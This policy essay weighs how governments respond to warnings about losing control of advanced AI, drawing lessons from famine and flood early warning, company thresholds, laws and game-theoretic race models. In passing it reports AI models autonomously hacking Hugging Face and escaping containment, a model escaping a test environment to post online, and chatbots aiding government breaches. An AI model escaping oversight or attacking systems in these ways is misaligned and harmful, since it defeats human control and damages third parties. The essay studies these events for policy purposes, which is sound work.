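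Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", an order that imposes no duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 4 October he set up a task force and gave it 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. That made the report due at the beginning of February 2027, about half a year after the Hugging Face attack.

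### The British institute's letter

The AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and the government published the four-page letter the next day. This was a different kind of warning because the institute tests models for the government and does not sell them. The letter's central claim was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute said it believed this but remained "highly uncertain", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It added that no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

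Inc. Russia (2026) reports that in August, Claude did most of the work in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average researcher at OpenAI was directing agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither figure shows that AI can develop a new model alone, and Anthropic had recorded no such case. But if agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to rely on other AI systems to check them.

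The institute's tests of hacking ability support the same conclusion. In 2025 it found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year and the second by more than 5.

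The institute acknowledged that many of its figures were the companies' own internal estimates. It also acknowledged that progress could slow if computing power or training data ran short, or if models could not interpret ambiguous results. It gave no probability, so the letter is closer to a FEWS NET "risk of famine" statement than to a famine projection. A slowdown in 2027 would not show that the institute was wrong to warn.

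One drawback of waiting for better evidence about advanced AI is that the clearest measure of the danger may lag behind it, as the death rate does in a famine. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that, according to the letter, signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so officials may learn of a new ability late.

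Burnham responded the day the letter came out. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and use of AI for the public good. Burnham also promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

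The institute had been briefing Burnham for days, and he chose when to publish its letter, so this was less of a one-day response than it looks. He cited £500 million from the Budget, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review, but the government had already announced that money. It covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as tests of frontier AI, so the amount for work on loss of control may be much smaller. Ministers also had a more immediate reason to act, because of a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham believed had used AI tools.

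None of the measures required developers to make their models safer. The institute planned to publish draft standards within weeks, but these would be voluntary. The G20 leaders are due to consider the compact on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham said that the world could not wait for the summit. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown about fivefold by then.

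He had also arranged for King Charles to host a meeting on AI principles on 4 December. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December.

The United States spends much less on this kind of testing. Its equivalent of the British institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

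### Company thresholds as warning levels

AI has no public scale like the IPC's. The nearest equivalent is the set of capability thresholds in companies' safety policies. Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Each company names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. It also sets out stronger safeguards for models that reach a threshold.

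Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Unlike a famine classification, which is a trailing indicator, this threshold can be met before the acceleration is observed.

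Five days earlier METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to help from AI, though with substantial uncertainty. The public can check little of this, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying that releasing it could help competitors. METR also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

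On 30 November Anthropic announced two measures to slow its own work. It would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Amodei had proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days. Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Reuters, describes the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure to release profitable models. Amodei said he might lengthen the wait later.

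These thresholds are much weaker warnings than IPC phases. A donor can compare Phase 4 in Somalia with Phase 4 in Sudan, but each AI company uses its own categories and tests. Each company also chooses what happens when it crosses a threshold, and can rewrite its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

In an OpenAI proposal on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a common approach in which society would set successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and companies would show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Such limits would need an agreed way to measure AI against human ability, and it is unclear even what counts as recursive self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish it from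 routine AI development, in which engineers already use AI every day.

### Which responses bind anyone

| Kind of response | Main examples | What it requires of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Bletchley Declaration (2023); leaders' call for control and White House accord (September 2026) | Nothing enforceable |
| Institutions | British AI institute (2023); American task force (October 2026); British cabinet committee (November 2026) | Nothing directly; they test, advise or coordinate |
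| Spending | £700 million in Britain across two announcements; about $10 million a year for the American institute | Nothing |
| Binding rules | EU AI Act (2024); laws in California, New York and Illinois; American ban on two models (June 2026) | Safety plans, incident reports or audits; for 18 days, loss of access to two models |

California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report critical incidents within 15 days. Developers still write their own policies, but they can face a fine for breaking the ones they have published, which gives company thresholds some legal force.

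New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That is less than a millionth of the valuation Anthropic was seeking, so publicity may matter more to a large company than the fine. Unlike New York, Illinois will require independent audits every year from 2028. California created a system for approving AI auditors in October 2026.

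Rising warnings alone do not explain the state laws. California and New York passed their main laws in 2025, while the federal government was moving the other way. In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* (2026) describes that order as background to the June order. Illinois's governor signed its law in July 2026, probably too soon for the Hugging Face attack to have caused it. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which had similar provisions, but had not passed it.

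A legal threshold can also become outdated. The California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. The law still covers a company that has trained any model above the threshold, but training computation no longer reliably identifies the most capable models.

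The EU has the broadest binding rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission's power to fine them was due to begin in August 2026. Europe's leaders also worry about falling behind. In their first detailed discussion of AI, in November 2026, they concentrated on competitiveness and new computing centres, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026).

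China has required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023, mainly to control their output. It signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the leaders' call of September 2026. On 20 September, however, senior Chinese and American officials promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Its commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the controls would also protect Chinese technology from foreign rivals and would not limit what Chinese laboratories can build in China.

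### Whether the public has tired of the warnings

American polls up to 2025 show little sign of warning fatigue, though warnings about extinction from AI have now continued for more than three years without a catastrophe. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, then stayed almost level at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025.

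The American and British governments became less cautious about AI in 2025, but those figures show that public concern hardly changed, so public fatigue is a poor explanation for the shift. Both governments gave other reasons at the time, mainly economic growth and competition with China.

But Pew's question is about AI in daily life, not losing control of it. People may worry about their jobs, their children's education or the electricity used by data centres, which were the main AI issues in the American midterm campaign of 2026. Concern about these issues could grow even if people had stopped listening to warnings of extinction.

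Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judges that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. However, campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, and those backed by the industry did poorly. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. Politicians may therefore see more to gain from acting on AI than they did in 2025, although Trump can veto any bill.

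Attention also seems to have grown in Britain. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since he took office in July. He had an interest in saying so, having just made AI the theme of his G20 presidency, but the number of official statements since September supports his claim. The increase followed several real attacks as well as more warnings, so it cannot show how long people would keep listening to warnings alone.

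## How far the past cases apply to advanced AI

An official deciding how to respond to an AI warning has less evidence than one responding to a famine or flood warning, and would give up more by acting.

### What is different about AI

The cost-loss rule requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Forecasters can estimate the chance of a flood from past floods, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so any estimate for AI is a matter of judgement. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that experts' forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude.

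The missing probability matters more for expensive measures than for cheap ones. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A reporting law that cost $1 billion and avoided 1 per cent of that loss would be worth having at any probability above 0.1 per cent. A long pause in development that cost $5 trillion and avoided half the loss would be worth having only at a probability above 10 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent should therefore both support the law, though only the second should support the pause.

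AI also lacks an agreed measure of danger, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a company has crossed one of its own thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI, a loss that would probably be gradual at first and then sudden. The framework could become a common scale, but only if companies shared the necessary data.

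Many of the loudest warnings about advanced AI come from companies that build and sell it. Aid agencies also have an interest in alarming donors, but they do not cause the famines they warn about.

Continuing AI development is also much more attractive than staying on course was in most earlier cases. A donor that prevents a famine gives up only money, while a country that slows AI may also give up medical advances, economic growth and military strength. American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Climate change is the closest match here, because fossil fuels are also profitable and useful.

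Governments have had decades to respond to climate change, but AI progress could become much faster if AI systems take over AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so governments would be too late if they began only after such systems arrived.

AI looks more like the ozone problem in that production is concentrated. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. A rule covering those factories would reach most of the industry.

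### Whether a warning shot would work

In the AI debate, a warning shot is a limited incident that reveals a larger danger and might prompt preventive policy. Advocates of halting frontier AI development have proposed seven tests of whether a warning shot would succeed in prompting such policy. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 passes most of them.

| Test | What it asks | The Hugging Face attack |
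|---|---|---|
| Likely | Could such an event plausibly happen? | Yes, it did |
| Timely | Would it come early enough for prevention? | Probably, but nobody knows how much time is left |
| Visceral | Would people feel its effects? | Hardly; no deaths and no loss of essential services |
| Sudden | Would it happen within a short period? | Yes |
| Unexpected | Would it surprise the people who need persuading? | Many politicians, but few specialists |
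| Attributed to AI | Would people see AI as the cause? | Yes, because OpenAI confirmed it |
| Backlash | Would it turn people against further development? | Only some of them |

Reactions to the attack were mixed. Hugging Face's chief executive called the models' autonomy "quite mind-blowing" and thanked OpenAI's team (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to build a way to shut down their models. Such an attack can also increase demand for AI, because companies want the same models for defence.

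The tests are a useful checklist, but nobody has shown that they predict what governments do. The backlash test also assumes success means restraining AI development, so an incident that led only to much safer testing would count as a failure.

Several incidents before the Hugging Face attack had much less effect. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes how an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, stealing hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that a model had escaped a test environment and posted on public websites, but the details were deep in a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face attack drew attention partly because the companies themselves said it was important. That fits the research on credible messengers, but the attack itself was also more alarming,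 because no human directed it and the models exploited previously unknown software flaws.

*Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is more pessimistic. It argues that each small escape attempt by an AI makes the next one seem like old news, and that a weak AI's failed attempt may reveal little about an AI strong enough to succeed. It also cites COVID-19. Researchers still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, but the possibility that it did was not enough to make governments ban the riskiest experiments on viruses.

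The public reaction in September 2026 suggests that repetition doesn't always make warnings seem stale. Prospect's sceptical essay *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* notes that Coxon's and Hubinger's claims were years old but still had an enormous impact.

### Why a shared disaster may not stop a race

Even a very frightening warning might not stop developers if each expects a rival to carry on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this problem mathematically as a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

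Let V be the value of a safe AGI, S the share of it that goes to the country that comes second, and I the leader's investment. The system is safe with probability π. If it is not, each country suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a country compares leading with following, the term cancels out, and leading is better whenever

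V > I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π].

D does not appear in this threshold, so a worse disaster does nothing to discourage deployment.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the investment is $1 trillion, the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each country $100 trillion. A country then does better by leading than by following if the prize exceeds about $1.1 trillion, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds about $12.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". With a prize of $5 trillion, the leader expects to lose $6.5 trillion and the follower $10 trillion, so both would be better off if neither deployed.

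This result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If holding back might lead the rival to hold back too, the risk of disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison. In the example, deploying at once is then better only if the rival is more than 65 per cent likely to deploy anyway. If the disaster would cost $200 trillion, that threshold rises to 82.5 per cent, so a larger danger does strengthen the case for holding back.

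This explains why nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account. A country that does not launch its missiles has a good chance of avoiding nuclear war, so the harm a war would do is a reason to wait. It also helps explain why Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion with a RAND model. They studied countries that could still choose whether to race, and found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of coming first.

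Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful for today's systems. When Anthropic restricted access to a powerful security tool in April 2026, OpenAI released its own soon afterwards, according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. The assumption may fit a future system that improves itself very quickly, but nobody has observed one.

Tan concludes that a warning shot would not slow the race by itself, and could speed it up if each side thinks its own system is safer. In Tan's example, a country that gives its own system a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 85 per cent has an extra $5 trillion incentive to go first. But a warning shot could change what each side expects the other to do. If it led to an agreement that both sides could verify, it would remove the condition that drives the race.

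Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. One gives the second country a share of the prize, which would have to be about 48 per cent in the example. Another requires the leader to post a deposit and lose it for deploying an uncertified system. In the model, the deposit must be twice the loss from a disaster, or $200 trillion in the example, which Tan accepts is impossible. But that figure is too high for the rule Tan describes, because in the equation the leader loses the deposit only if disaster strikes. If the leader lost it for any uncertified deployment, $20 trillion would be enough. No company could pay that either, but smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments.

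### The closing window

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if governments can still act later. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier development, asks how they might lose that ability. Barnett starts from a possible international agreement that would ban the largest training runs, gather AI chips in monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade.

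Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement unworkable, in four groups: governments could lose track of the chips, the limit on training could stop working, someone could build a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint could become politically impossible. Barnett considers four of the 15 reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse.

Each year, more efficient training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by an estimated factor of three to sixty. At the lower rate, the requirement falls a thousandfold in a little over six years, and at the higher rate in under two. Any fixed limit on computation would eventually let developers train dangerous models on equipment too small to monitor.

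Building a dangerous model is also almost irreversible. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The files of the largest openly available models fit on a portable hard drive, and a government has no reliable way to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

Political resistance to limits on AI could also grow. People and businesses may come to depend on the technology, and richer companies can spend more on lobbying against limits.

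With advanced AI, governments would have no clear signal that it was too late to act effectively. In the earlier cost-loss example, late action became less effective over months, and a government could estimate how much time it had. With AI, late action could become nearly useless at a date that officials recognise only afterwards.

Barnett therefore recommends cheap steps that keep the option open: tracking chips and what models can do, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, and talking to rival governments. This resembles preparing and then waiting, the cheapest strategy in the earlier example.

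However, none of these steps would stop training methods from improving or companies from building a dangerous model, which are among the changes Barnett considers hardest to reverse. Another drawback is that the steps could strengthen the largest cloud companies, because Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead.

### Planning without a forecast

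Mengesha and colleagues propose planning for a crisis without first deciding how likely it is. They criticise governments for ranking risks by probability and harm, then preparing for the highest-ranked ones. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread widely.

The British assessment behind that register excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. The likelihood floor should not exclude AI if officials take the warnings even slightly seriously. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within ten years is roughly 1 per cent a year, or 1,000 times the floor. The two-year limit is a greater obstacle because a government may need longer than that to write a law or train specialists.

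Mengesha and colleagues also argue that thresholds can delay action, because governments may disagree about where a threshold should be or whether anyone has crossed it. They propose instead listing the capabilities a government would need in many different crises. For example, officials can ask today who would detect an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down.

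The full plan would compare 65 government capabilities with 28 scenarios that cover loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks. For each pair, assessors would ask whether the capability is relevant, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help, and what harm it might do.

A pilot covered only 13 capabilities. The researchers judged that governments could not improvise 12 of them in a typical crisis, and that responding to some loss-of-control scenarios would require as many as 12 at once. Coordination within government and between countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies they tried. But the ratings came from the researchers themselves, with at most two per capability, so the pilot is better evidence that the method is workable than that the ranking is right.

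The method also leaves out timing. It can show that a government needs the power to shut down a data centre, but not when to use that power. Officials would still need a threshold for using it, or at least a rule about who decides.

### Whether the warnings are exaggerated

Some critics think that the companies' warnings are partly advertising. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that if a technology seems powerful enough to end civilisation, buyers will think it can easily handle office emails. In April 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman similarly called Anthropic's decision to restrict its security tool "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI then restricted its own security tool.

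Serazio accepts that the risk may be real even if the warning helps sales. The warnings may also be poor marketing. In March 2026, 57 per cent of respondents to an NBC poll cited by Fast Company said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Investors may react differently from the public, so the poll does not rule out a commercial motive, but it makes marketing a less convincing explanation for everything the companies say.

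Prospect's essay argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as job losses, disinformation and the power of technology companies. Three online experiments by the University of Zurich, with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, give some evidence against this. Participants who read about catastrophic AI risks remained more worried about present problems than about catastrophic ones, according to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). The research on COVID-19 and climate concern similarly found that one worry did not clearly displace the other. But the experiments measured participants' opinions, so they do not show whether talk of extinction affects how ministers divide their time.

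Klonick objects on more practical grounds. She thinks warnings about runaway machines lead politicians to choose the wrong rules, which are hard to repeal once companies have built systems around them, as with the cookie notices on websites. In her view, the Hugging Face attack exposed a company that had lowered its own safeguards and contained its models badly, with no outside oversight.

She understates the models' part in it, since they also found previously unknown security flaws. But the remedies she prefers, including independent audits, compulsory incident reports and liability for harm to others, would be useful whether or not AI threatens humanity. CNAS takes loss of control more seriously and also recommends compulsory reporting. A reporting law would do little harm if it proved unnecessary, whereas a needless halt could delay medical treatments and economic growth for years.

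### Whether leaders will act to save themselves

Some AI safety researchers expect politicians to act before a disaster because an AI catastrophe could kill them too, whereas famine in Somalia did not threaten the lives of ministers in London. On this view, the better comparison is nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had used one.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring than it sounds. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in 1946, but they could not agree on the terms and built thousands more. They did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963. As in Tan's model, leaders can fear a weapon and still want to have it before their rivals do.

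Personal danger does not guarantee that leaders will act promptly at home either. Boris Johnson did not act promptly on COVID-19 in February 2020, although he was at risk himself, and he was in intensive care by early April. Leaders must first believe that the danger is real and close, and Donald Trump publicly dismissed the danger from advanced AI in September 2026.

### Which remedies transfer

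AI has no measurement as hard to dispute as the river levels that triggered payments in Bangladesh, but governments could use events as triggers instead. For instance, if a model escaped from a test environment, a rule could automatically bring in outside inspectors and suspend similar tests until the inspectors reported. Such a rule would take effect only after something had gone wrong, but it would not require agreement on how close AI is to human ability.

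Even a trigger based on events depends on someone reporting them. OpenAI seems to have learned of the Hugging Face attack only when the victim announced it, about a week after the models escaped. Companies also face less pressure to disclose incidents that harm nobody outside the company. The Institute for Law & AI argues that mandatory reporting would narrow the gap between what companies and governments know.

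People who can give independent warnings are therefore at least as valuable for AI as for famine. They need access to companies' internal models, which were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, according to CNAS. Proposed budgets for the American testing centre range from $59 million to $100 million a year. The higher figure is about 0.014 per cent of what American companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

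Preparing plans in advance is the practice that transfers most easily to AI, because a government can do it without settling how likely a catastrophe is. A bill on AI incident reporting had been before Congress for almost a month when OpenAI disclosed the attack, so legislators had something ready to consider. But governments can also use a crisis to carry out a plan that does not fit it. The Yudkowsky and Soares website gives the example of the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 2001, even though Iraq had not carried out those attacks.

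### Whether frequent warnings risk fatigue

Public worry about AI is widespread, but it has not changed how most people behave. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 Americans, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Of the chatbot users surveyed, 85 per cent found the programs at least somewhat helpful.

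People can worry about extinction from AI and still use chatbots, because one person quitting them does almost nothing to reduce the risk. Their continued use is therefore not evidence of fatigue. Fatigue would show as falling concern among people who had heard many warnings, which a single survey cannot detect.

People may respond differently to different warnings about AI. TechCentral.ie's sceptical December 2026 column *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* mocks predictions that AI will wipe out life, but takes seriously a warning that AI could soon break widely used encryption. That warning came with a specific remedy, since technology companies were urging organisations to adopt stronger encryption. One column is weak evidence of how the public responds, but it fits the advice that a warning should include something the recipient can do.

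A false-alarm effect may be a greater danger than fatigue, because some of the warnings give dates. If AI agents have not taken over the internet by September 2027, the end of the period Amodei gave in his essay, critics can cite the missed date, as they did before the invasion of Ukraine. The British institute's letter gave no date or probability, so it avoids this criticism, but its warning is also harder to test.
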